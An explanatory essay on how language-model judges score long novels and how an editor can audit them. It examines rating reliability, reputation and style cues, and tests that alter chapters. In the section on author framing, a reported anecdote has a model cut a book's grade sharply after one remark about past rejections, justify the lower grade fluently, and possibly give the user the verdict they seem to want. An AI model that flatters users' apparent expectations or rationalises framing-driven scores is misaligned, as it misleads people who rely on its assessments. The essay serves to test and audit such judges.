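Readers often disagree about long books. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten machine-written books that averaged 49,000 words. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers blame the subjectivity of the task and the difficulty of following such long texts. Wang and colleagues got about 0.74, but they used trained annotators, detailed guidelines and shorter fiction.

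Disagreement between individuals matters less when many people rate each book. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and even a perfect judge can't be expected to have a correlation with that average above √R. Treating 0.17 as the reliability of one rating gives R = 0.67 for ten readers and 0.95 for a hundred. The highest possible correlation is then 0.82 with ten readers and 0.98 with a hundred. Random disagreement therefore can't explain the low correlations on LongStoryEval if most of its books have hundreds of ratings.

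Averaging doesn't remove differences between the groups of people who rate each book. The readers of the fifth volume in a series are mostly people who liked the first four. A literary novel that wins a prize may attract readers who would not normally choose it, and its average may suffer. Some readers are also stricter than others. Yang and Jin corrected for this when training NovelCritique by adjusting each rating S:

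S′ = (S − μᵤ) / σᵤ × σₚ + μₚ

Here μᵤ and σᵤ are the mean and standard deviation of that reader's ratings, and μₚ and σₚ are those for the whole site. Suppose the site's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. A four-star rating becomes 3 if it comes from a generous reader with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but 5 if it comes from a strict reader with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The test used ordinary averages instead, so a judge could lose points for ranking two books correctly when one of them had stricter readers.

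Written reviews also overrepresent readers with strong opinions. On average, 31% of the one-star ratings in LongStoryEval came with a review, compared with 17% of the three-star ratings. To keep a judge from learning too much from these readers, Yang and Jin removed reviews until the mix of stars in each book's reviews matched the mix in its ratings.

An average also hides disagreement among readers. A novel that gets 5 stars from half its readers and 3 from the other half has the same average as one that gets 4 from everyone. The essay experiment's author also stresses that popularity differs from quality. A judge that predicted popular taste perfectly would reproduce its prejudices, and might reject an unusual book that a good editor would want to publish.

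For the editor's mystery, the most serious limitation is that a rating doesn't show what readers noticed. They may give the book 4.1 stars because they like the detective and never wonder how the housekeeper knew the heir's name. A judge that notices this plot hole and gives the book 3.5 would then look less accurate than one that predicts 4.1.

Readers' comments would be a stricter test than their ratings. Yang and colleagues condensed 97,500 reviews into 22,100 points that readers broadly shared about particular books. For example, readers of a historical novel about transporting lychees in Tang dynasty China praised its research into the period's accounts and procedures but complained that the characters thought like modern people. The researchers used these points to train a judge, but an editor could also use them to test one. If a judge independently makes the same complaint as readers,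 that is stronger evidence that it used the text than if it only comes close to their average rating.

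## Titles, reputation, style and other cues that can replace reading

A judge can agree with readers without following the plot if it picks up something else that is related to readers' ratings. It could do so in four ways:

| Substitute for reading | What the judge relies on | Why its scores could match readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The book's description | Title, genre and premise | Readers rate some kinds of book higher than others |
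| Knowledge from training | Reviews, prizes, or the text of a famous book | The model may have learned what readers think of the book |
| Features of the prose | Vocabulary, imagery and sentence structure | Readers enjoy good prose, and a good stylist may also plot well |
| Framing in the prompt | Remarks about the author or the manuscript's history | Readers often know the author's name and record too |

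The editor's mystery is unpublished, so a model can't have learned its reputation. The other three substitutes are still available.

### The book's description

Yang and colleagues tested how well two judges could predict readers' ratings of the 90 ChangJuan test novels from the title and premise alone. The table compares these results with the same judges' results when they also had a plot summary and three excerpts. All figures are multiplied by 100.

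| Judge | Tau, title and premise | Tau, with summary and excerpts | Pearson, title and premise | Pearson, with summary and excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 36.9 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 24.6 | 41.7 | 26.6 | 58.6 |

The researchers tested whether the models had already learned about these books in training. A model that had memorized the ratings would do almost as well with only the title as with the summary. Agreement fell sharply without the summary, so they concluded that prior exposure to the books was a minor problem.

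The remaining agreement is about three times what chance typically produces with 90 books. Given the title and premise, GPT-5 ordered about 60% of pairs of novels the way readers did, compared with 73% when it had the summary and excerpts. It may have recognised some of the books or their authors. The premise itself may also be informative, since it reveals the genre, subject and likely audience. Removing the title and any names in the premise would help separate these explanations.

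DeepSeek-Chat reached a tau of 24.6 from the title and premise, about the same as two weaker models reached with the summary and excerpts (24.7 for Llama 3.3-70B and 24.8 for Qwen3-8B). A tau of about 25 on these novels is therefore no evidence that a judge used the story.

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Chat, the extra material clearly helped. *Partial correlation* measures how closely a judge's scores follow readers' ratings once the part that the description can predict is removed from both:

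(a − bρ) / √((1 − b²)(1 − ρ²))

Here a is the Pearson correlation between readers' ratings and the scores based on the summary, b is the correlation between readers' ratings and the scores based on the title and premise, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Yang and colleagues don't report ρ, but when a is larger than b the result can't be lower than

√((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

This minimum is 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for DeepSeek-Chat. The description therefore explains only a modest part of their agreement with readers.

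It is less clear which part of the extra material helped, because Yang and colleagues did not compare a judge that had only the summary with one that had only the excerpts. When they replaced the representative excerpts with random paragraphs, tau fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5 and 3.4 for DeepSeek-Chat. The three excerpts may have contributed a lot, since GPT-5's language scores matched readers' ratings better than its plot scores did.

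### Reputation and famous texts

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 mini score 100 short stories in two ways. In one condition it received the text without the title or author, and an instruction to use only the text. In the other it received only the title and author, and an instruction to report what critics and scholars think of the work. Fifty stories were classics by authors such as Kafka, Joyce and Woolf, 30 came from pulp magazines, and 20 were machine-written. The average scores, from 1 to 5, were almost identical:

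| Quality | Text only | Title and author only |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural representation | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Emotional and psychological depth | 3.98 | 3.93 |
| Philosophical depth | 3.60 | 3.59 |

Wang and Zhou see this as a sign of robustness. If a close reading and the accumulated opinion of critics lead to the same score, both may reflect real qualities of the story. They conclude that the method should work equally well for new writing that has no reputation. But they acknowledge that a model may associate a familiar style with a well-known work even without a title.

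Alternatively, the model may have used the text for little more than recognizing the book. Even without the title, a model can easily identify a story in which Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect. It could then give the score it associates with *The Metamorphosis*, whether or not it saw the title.

The averages are inconclusive because they don't show whether each story got the same score from its text as from its title. Suppose one story scores 3 from its text and 5 from its title, while another scores 5 from its text and 3 from its title. Both conditions average 4, but they rank the stories in opposite order. Wang and Zhou's significance tests also compare averages. Correlating the text and title scores across stories would be more informative, as would ratings by human critics, which the study did not collect.

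The title condition is especially puzzling for the machine-written stories, which came from a public dataset and presumably have no critical literature. Wang and Zhou don't state which titles and author names they supplied for these stories. They still prompted the model for a scholarly consensus, and it returned a score every time.

Those scores were probably close to the ones it gave from the text. The overall averages differed by at most 0.05, so the average for 20 of the 100 stories can't have changed by more than 0.25 unless the other 80 stories changed in the opposite direction. With no text or critics to draw on, the model may have based its scores on the author's name, if it was a language model's, or on not recognizing the story. The similar scores can't show that the text and the critics support each other, because no critics had written about these stories.

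Reputation may not fully explain the scores either. Across both conditions, the classics averaged 4.02 and the pulp stories 3.85. A judge that relied mainly on literary prestige might have scored them further apart, although some of the pulp authors, such as H. P. Lovecraft, are also famous.

Models can know the text of a few famous books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models could reproduce a few well-known books almost in full, though in most of their experiments the models recovered 10% or less of the book. A model can know a book's reputation without remembering its text, so low recovery doesn't rule out that it is relying on prior knowledge instead of reading. Using recent or unpublished books is a better safeguard, which is why NoCha uses new novels.

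### Prize-winning novels without their titles

Withholding the title can also limit the influence of reputation. In *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 score ten chapters from each of 4,000 popular Chinese web novels and the first ten chapters of 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, one of China's most prestigious awards for novels. The judge received one chapter at a time, with no title or author in the instructions. The prize winners scored near the top of the range for web novels, which the researchers took as confirmation that the judge can identify literary merit.

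This design avoids the most direct problem in the SAGE study, but the judge may still have recognised some of the prize winners, perhaps from their characters' names alone. Lin and colleagues don't report a check for this. One could ask the model to name the book each chapter comes from, then see whether the prize winners it failed to recognise also scored highly.

Even if reputation played no part, the result concerns only the novels' openings. The judge never received two chapters of a prize winner in the same input, and it received nothing after chapter 10, so the scores could have been the same even if all these novels ended badly.

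The criteria may also explain the ranking. One rewards the number and quality of metaphors, symbols and paradoxes, and another rewards the frequency of sensory description. Literary novels may score well on both because of their style, regardless of plot.

Machine-written chapters in the same study show how far style can raise a score. Lin and colleagues gave 24 models plot outlines and the scoring criteria and had them write chapters. Nine models averaged above the 98th percentile of the web novels, and the best, Qwen3-235B, reached the 99.9th percentile. The judge can't have known these chapters by reputation because they were new.

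In one example, several models wrote the same fantasy confrontation. Qwen3-235B began with a sea of clouds churning like boiling lava around a floating island. GLM-4-9B wrote a plainer version, in which a crowd watches three figures under a vast sky. Over the whole test, Qwen3-235B averaged 4.52 out of 5 for literary devices, while GLM-4-9B, which finished at the 8th percentile, averaged 2.14.

The judge seems to have applied the criteria much as people would. Three annotators used the same eight criteria on a sample of the chapters and ranked the models in nearly the same order. But this agreement doesn't show that the criteria capture what makes a novel good. The models were given the criteria, whereas the web novelists had not written for this scoring system.

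The eight scores also rose and fell together, with a single factor accounting for 75.6% of the variation among them. Lin and colleagues interpret this factor as overall narrative quality, but it could equally be the effect of the prose on the judge's scores for every criterion.

### When impressive prose raises the score

Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, tested whether a model would reward literary-sounding prose that made no sense. According to The News, he asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate increasingly far-fetched versions of a plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain, scoring each out of 10 for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. The texts were very short, so long inputs did not cause the failure.

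Longer texts can also impress a judge just by containing more material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which compares model judges with human experts on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other long texts. The texts average 9,250 tokens, or about two chapters of the editor's mystery.

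The researchers tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, each with up to four kinds of guidance. Accuracy averaged 56.4% over all 32 combinations. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to compare against, reached 67.4%. Choosing at random between two texts would give 50%, but the comparison is rough because failing to return a verdict counted as wrong.

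One case shows how a judge can mistake abundant detail for substance. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general methods and software commands, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

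A mystery could mislead a judge in the same way. Suppose it has thirty chapters of interviews, floor plans and period detail, but only two sentences on how the housekeeper knew the heir's name. A judge that rewards the amount of detail might praise the intricate plotting, but a reader who wanted to know who did it would feel cheated.

On creative writing, where the texts averaged about 3,500 tokens, the judges agreed with people's preferences 57.8% of the time. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference. Accuracy did not fall as the texts got longer, so length was not the main difficulty, at least in this range.

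The order of the texts was a larger problem for some judges. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each creative-writing pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of the pairs, choosing the text in the same position both times. Each of these pairs counts as half right, so the judge's overall accuracy of 58.4% implies that it chose the text people preferred in about 72% of the remaining pairs, if there were no ties.

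### Predicting success from style

Studies of book success suggest that prose is related to what readers like, so a judge that rated books by their prose could agree with readers to some extent. *Book Success Prediction with Pretrained Sentence Embeddings and Readability Scores* describes early work by Ashok and colleagues, who used word choice, sentiment and grammar to predict how often people downloaded novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They argued that the more successful novels were harder to read. Maharjan and colleagues later used similar features to predict Goodreads ratings.

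*Letting Emotions Flow* (2018) argues that both of these studies considered only a fragment of each book and so missed important emotional changes elsewhere in the story. It tries instead to predict success from the way emotions develop. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain what makes a book enjoyable. But if a fragment is enough to predict success better than chance, a model judge could match readers' judgments to some extent by relying on the style of one chapter.

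A judge that relied on style would make predictable mistakes. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, which predicted readers' ratings of how literary a novel is, underrated some literary novels written in plain prose, with shorter sentences and more common words than the model associated with literature. One was Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending*, which reviewers had praised for its carefully polished sentences.

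An editor can look for this bias by comparing the judge's errors on plain and ornate books. If the judge gives plainly written novels lower scores than readers do, and ornate ones higher scores, its overall agreement with readers depends partly on style. The bias could matter a great deal for the editor's mystery if the author writes short, simple sentences and puts all the ingenuity into the plot.

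### What the judge learns about the author

Information about the author can be a good predictor of a book's success. *Using Full-Text Content to Characterize and Identify Best Seller Books* (2022) describes a system that predicts a new book's sales partly from the author's previous sales. A judge that knows the author's record could therefore match the public's response to some extent without reading any of the text. The danger is that it still relies on this record when it has the whole book.

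In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a controlled experiment on how authorship labels affect judgments of style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version for 30 of the styles. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 models which of the two passages better matched the intended style. Some received no labels, some received correct labels, and some received swapped labels.

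| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Changing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3, although the passages stayed the same. The effect on the models was similar when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the main cause. In a second experiment, with stories by 14 models, the effect was 25.8 points.

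In SAGE, if GPT-5 mini was given a language model's name as the author of a machine-written story, the name alone could have lowered the score.

The passages in this experiment were short. The only test found at book length is an anecdote in *When Evaluating Literary Fiction*, in which a novelist describes asking Gemini 3 to grade a 450,000-word book. The grade fell from 87 to 35 when the novelist added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times. Labels might still matter less for books than for short passages, because a whole novel gives a judge far more evidence to weigh against a label.

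On the prompt's scale, 80 meant an award winner and 40 meant commercial fiction. The model also gave an articulate justification for the lower grade, again citing real weaknesses in the book.

The trial involved one book and apparently one run of each prompt, so some of the drop could be random. But chance could plausibly explain the whole drop only if the model's grades varied by about 25 points from run to run. The novelist also reports swings of 20 to 60 points on short pieces, but gives no detailed results.

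The post suggests three possible causes. Information near the start of a prompt may anchor the response, the model may imitate prejudices in publishing, or it may give users the verdict they seem to want. The trial can't distinguish between them. Moving the sentence to the end of the prompt would test the first. Attributing the rejections to a different publisher would test the third, because the user would have no past decision to defend.

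A proper experiment at this length would be affordable. It could test 20 novels with three prompts, one mentioning past rejections, one mentioning past publications and one mentioning neither. Running each combination of novel and prompt five times would take 300 readings. For novels of average length, the input would cost about $300 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Framing is unlikely to explain why the judge agreed with readers in ChangJuan or LongStoryEval, because the researchers gave it the same instructions for every book. The risk is greater in everyday use, where each manuscript may arrive with a different cover letter. If one letter mentions a prize and another mentions years of rejection, the judge may rank the manuscripts by their letters instead of their text.

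An editor can keep information about the author from affecting the score by removing the author's name and any cover letter, and using the same neutral prompt for every manuscript. The editor can also test the judge by scoring a few manuscripts twice, once with a favourable remark about the author and once with an unfavourable one. If changing the remark moves the score by a whole star and the manuscripts typically differ by half a star, the judge's rankings are unreliable whenever the prompt contains such information.

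## Testing a judge by altering the book

An editor can find out what a judge relies on by changing some chapters of the mystery, keeping the title, premise and author's name the same, and having the judge score it again with the same prompt. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, something in those chapters affected it, since the details that stayed the same can't explain the change. The measure of dependence defined earlier is based on this comparison.

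Correlating a judge's scores with readers' ratings is a less direct test than altering the book, because it compares different books. Question answering is also less direct, because it shows only what a model can report when asked.

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. Both models were right at least 70% of the time when the passages were far apart. The researchers then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, destroying the plot, and asked about the new order. Accuracy did not change significantly. The models could evidently track where a passage was without following the story, so a correct answer can reveal little about whether a model followed it.

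No published study appears to have altered a full-length novel and measured the effect on a judge's quality score. The existing experiments use shorter texts or tasks other than scoring.

### Five alterations

| Alteration | Example in the mystery | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete chapters | Remove chapters 14 to 16 | The judge misses the events or notices the gap |
| Shuffle chapters | Put chapters 5 to 25 in random order | The judge follows the sequence of events |
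| Plant a contradiction | The man murdered in chapter 5 eats breakfast in chapter 15 | The judge compares distant chapters when it scores |
| Replace the ending | The vicar confesses, though no clue points to the vicar | The judge checks the solution against the clues |
| Weaken the prose of one stretch | Retell chapters 14 to 16 in flat, repetitive sentences | The quality of those pages affects the score |

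Weak prose is the easiest damage for a judge to detect, because each altered page is worse even when read alone. If weakening the prose in one part of the book doesn't lower the score, the judge probably gives that part little weight. A lower score, however, doesn't show whether the judge can connect chapters.

Shuffling whole chapters keeps every sentence and leaves the opening and ending in place. A judge that relied on the style of a few pages would give the shuffled book the same score. Shuffling individual sentences is a much weaker test because it makes every page incoherent, which even early models could detect. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) compared each story with 14 copies containing swapped sentences. The smallest version of GPT-2 gave the original the highest probability 97.8% of the time.

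Adding a contradiction to a book tests whether the judge connects distant parts of the text, and it changes too little to disturb the style. A new ending can test this too, if it is as well written and dramatic as the old one. Otherwise the judge may deduct points for a dull last chapter without noticing that the solution makes no sense.

### Planted contradictions

Contradictions are harder to plant than they seem, because a careless edit may change nothing important or turn the story into nonsense. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, developed a procedure for short stories:

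1. A model divides the story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. The researchers keep only the moderately important ones.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

In the mystery, the model might write a version in which the housekeeper can't read. In the combined book, she reads the letter in chapter 3 but asks the cook to read her a telegram in chapter 20. At least three people checked each altered story, and they accepted about 70% as having a real plot hole.

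Models then had to say whether a story contained a continuity error. Half the stories did, so guessing would give 50%:

| Who answered | Accuracy, stories averaging 731 words | Accuracy, stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |

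The models did little better than guessing on stories only 3% as long as the mystery. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are better evidence that length makes the task harder than they are of what current judges can do. The longer stories were also all fairy tales, which may have contributed to the drop. Models often mistook a bluff or a magical event for an error, while people's mistakes mostly came from overlooking details.

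That test asked for errors directly. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, came closer to testing a judge by asking for ratings. They used 25 pairs of short stories, each with a coherent and an incoherent version. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans to go out, which makes sense unless he is going to a formal restaurant. Six open-weight models rated coherence and quality from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt for each story:

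| Model | Coherence rating, coherent → incoherent version | Quality rating, coherent → incoherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 → 4.61 | 4.97 → 4.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.21 → 5.53 | 4.71 → 4.50 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 6.17 → 5.00 | 4.06 → 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 → 6.03 | 4.49 → 4.39 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, reasoning | 6.17 → 5.97 | 5.15 → 5.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.63 → 6.61 | 5.35 → 5.16 |

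Llama 3.1 70B deducted almost two points when asked about coherence but only 0.4 when asked about quality, so its quality score made little use of a contradiction the model could detect. A probe of the model's internal numbers told the versions apart 94% of the time just after the contradictory sentence and 82% of the time at the end of the story. For the four small models, accuracy at the end was only 60 to 68%. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction.

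The study has no human quality ratings for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.4 points is too small a deduction. Readers might consider Tim's jeans a minor blemish.

The models' internal measures also responded more strongly when an event clashed with its setting than when a character broke an established trait, while people's reading times did not differ between the two. A judge can flag jeans in a formal restaurant using general knowledge alone. An editor should therefore plant contradictions of facts specific to the book, such as the housekeeper's inability to read, which a judge can detect only by using the book.

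Human readers also miss many contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. A checking procedure built on OpenAI's o4-mini found 55% of them, and two professional web novelists found 17%. The novelists finished all 200 stories in two days, or about five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days, so careful readers would probably find more. Still, a judge whose score doesn't change because of one small contradiction may be behaving much as readers do.

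Li and colleagues also located the contradictions that models produced on their own in stories meant to be 8,000 to 10,000 words long. For six of the seven types of error, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24% of the way through and the contradiction 34 to 49% of the way through. In a 30-chapter novel, the fact would appear in chapter 6 or 7 and the contradiction between chapters 10 and 15. A judge that neglects the middle would be especially likely to miss such errors. Judging only the first half of a book would also miss many contradictions. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), models continued stories for 20 steps, and only 44% of the first contradictions in stories by frontier models had appeared by step 10.

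### Missing text

Models are often bad at noticing that something is missing, so a judge may overlook a deleted chapter even though that seems like more serious damage than a changed sentence. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The inputs averaged 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71 out of 100, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, all three models tested scored about 99.

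Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because attention works by matching queries to keys, and a deleted line has no key. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised performance by 36% on average, which supports this explanation.

A judge of a damaged novel has a harder task because it doesn't have the original. If the editor removes chapters 14 to 16, the judge can infer the gap only from later text, for instance when the detective refers in chapter 17 to an arrest that the book never describes.

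The same weakness appears when models act as judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judges compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing a correct note from one with added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flawed note left a fact out. Doctors in an earlier experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems to be specific to models.

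If deleting the middle doesn't lower a novel's score, the judge may be bad at detecting gaps anywhere, including in the opening. Weakening the middle is a better test of whether the judge neglects it.

The design of the judge can also matter. *HoWToBench* (2026) damaged 50 machine-written texts by removing or repeating up to three paragraphs or by changing the genre. A judge that followed a structured evaluation procedure lowered its scores after every type of damage, but a simpler model-based evaluator was less reliable.

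### Small edits in research papers

The longest texts in these scoring experiments are 133 research papers, from which Dycke and Gurevych made 391 damaged and 540 harmlessly edited versions. One damaging edit changed a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. The small difference in effect described earlier was not statistically significant for any reviewing system. But the researchers shortened papers to fit the length each model could handle effectively, so some systems may not have received the damaged passage. An editor should check that the altered chapters reach the judge.

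Current models do considerably better at comparing short texts. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research proposals of about 1,050 words, typically changing 2% of the text. A model saw each pair of versions in both orders and got credit only if it chose the sounder version both times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 43% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for guessing. This figure may understate Opus 5's ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy and estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid.

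Some models chose a flawed proposal because it was more specific or followed common practice. A judge might similarly mistake a contradictory detail in a novel for richer description. But the edit is much easier to find when the input contains both versions than when it contains a single long manuscript.

Most other tests of judges use even shorter texts. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the average text length in seven widely used tests ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. The editor's mystery is more than 250 times as long as the highest of those averages.

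### A worked audit

The editor can audit the judge on the full book. All the numbers in this example are invented. The editor makes three damaged versions of the 30-chapter mystery, weakening the prose of three chapters in each but keeping the events. The judge scores the original and each damaged version ten times, out of 100. Separate groups of readers rate the same four versions.

| Version | Judge's mean score | Judge's drop | Readers' drop |
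|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | – | – |
| Chapters 1–3 weakened | 66 | 12 | 9 |
| Chapters 14–16 weakened | 77 | 1 | 8 |
| Chapters 28–30 weakened | 70 | 8 | 10 |

The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 3 between runs, so the standard error of a difference between two means is

3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.3

The drops for the opening and the ending are about nine and six standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The drop for the middle is less than one standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the judge may have deducted a little, but almost certainly not 8 points.

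Readers deducted 8 points, so the damage to the middle was not harmless. Their average is uncertain too. If 100 people read each version and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the readers' drop is about 2.1. The 7-point gap between readers and judge is then about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

The input for the judge's 40 readings would cost about $38 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The 400 human readings would take about 2,400 hours. An editor who can't arrange that many could ask a few people who know the book how much each rewrite harms it, though people who know about an alteration may judge it more harshly than ordinary readers would.

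Ten runs on one rewrite also don't show whether the result depends on that rewrite. Another version of chapters 14 to 16 might be worse and lower the score by 5 points. Scoring five different rewrites twice each takes the same number of runs and gives the editor some idea of how much the score varies between rewrites.

### Asking about the damaged middle

Damage to chapters 14 to 16 barely affected the score, but the audit doesn't show why. The judge may have failed to process the chapters, or it may have processed them and given them almost no weight. To find out, the editor gives the judge the damaged book in a new request and asks how the writing in those chapters compares with the rest. The editor also asks this about the intact book, because some judges criticize any passage they are asked about. If the judge's answer doesn't mention the damage, the editor gives the judge the three chapters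 alone.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge identifies the weak prose in the full damaged book and doesn't criticise the intact chapters | It has access to the quality of the middle, but the score doesn't depend on it |
| It identifies the weak prose only when given the three chapters alone | It loses access in the long input |
| It doesn't identify the weak prose in either case | It doesn't share the readers' standard for good prose |

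Suppose the judge calls the chapters flat in nine of ten runs with the damaged book and one of ten with the intact book. It can then recognise the problem when a question points to it, but doesn't take it into account when asked for a score. That would be evidence against the fourth premise of the argument for one-pass scores.

The editor could then ask the judge to comment on every chapter before giving a score, and repeat the audit to see whether damage to the middle now affects the score. A similar change helped somewhat in the medical study, though the judge still missed most of the omissions. When prompted to list the facts in the transcript and check each against the note, it flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of correct ones.

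A judge may also ignore the criteria it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for judging answers to health questions and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17% did for one model's answers and 32% for another's. If a judge of novels behaves like this, asking it to pay more attention to the middle of the book may not help much.

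### Objections and remedies

An edit can leave traces that themselves affect the score. If a model rewrites chapters 1 to 3, the judge may react to the change of voice in chapter 4. The rewrite could even raise the score, since some judges favour machine-written prose. Ebadian and colleagues used an automatic check to reject pairs with unnatural wording or other signs of tampering. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change a verdict with paraphrases and format changes that should not.

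The editor can do the same by having the model that weakened the chapters also paraphrase the originals without making them worse. Suppose the paraphrased versions score 75, 78 and 77 for the opening, middle and ending. The damaged versions then score 9, 1 and 7 points lower. This means 3 of the 12 points lost for the opening were due to rewriting alone, while the result for the middle is unchanged. A strict comparison would give readers the paraphrased versions too.

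Deletion also shortens the book. Without chapters 14 to 16, the mystery is 10% shorter and the ending comes sooner, and either change could affect the score. The editor can instead replace the chapters with others of the same length that contain nothing relevant to the plot. To check whether the judge simply gives longer texts higher scores, the editor can add repeated sentences, which make the book longer but worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes this test.

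Deleting a passage may also leave its information elsewhere in the book. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A novel can repeat a fact in far more places. If the detective recounts the burnt letter in chapter 20, the solution still largely makes sense without chapter 3, so the judge has less reason to lower the score.

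Chapters also differ in importance, so the judge's score need not drop equally for each one. The human readers' drops provide a better standard because they show how much each stretch matters to them. It also helps to vary the amount of damage. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) replaced 10, 25, 50 or 75% of a text's sentences and checked that the share of changed text increased at each step. If the judge still gives the mystery a 77 after the editor ruins three quarters of the sentences in the middle, mild damage can't explain the result. Repeating the audit on several novels would show whether the judge neglects middles in general or just found these three chapters unimportant.

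A judge that gives almost every novel 5 out of 5 may give the same score to a slightly worse version, so its scores can hide damage. A 100-point scale may help, but some judges use only a few of the numbers. The editor can instead have the judge compare each version of the mystery with the same rival novel, putting the mystery first in half the runs. If the intact version wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the damage to the middle had little or no effect if the damaged version wins 69, and a large effect if it wins only 40. Comparing the intact and damaged versions directly would be more sensitive, but the judge could then find the edit by comparing the two texts, which it can't do when it scores a single manuscript.
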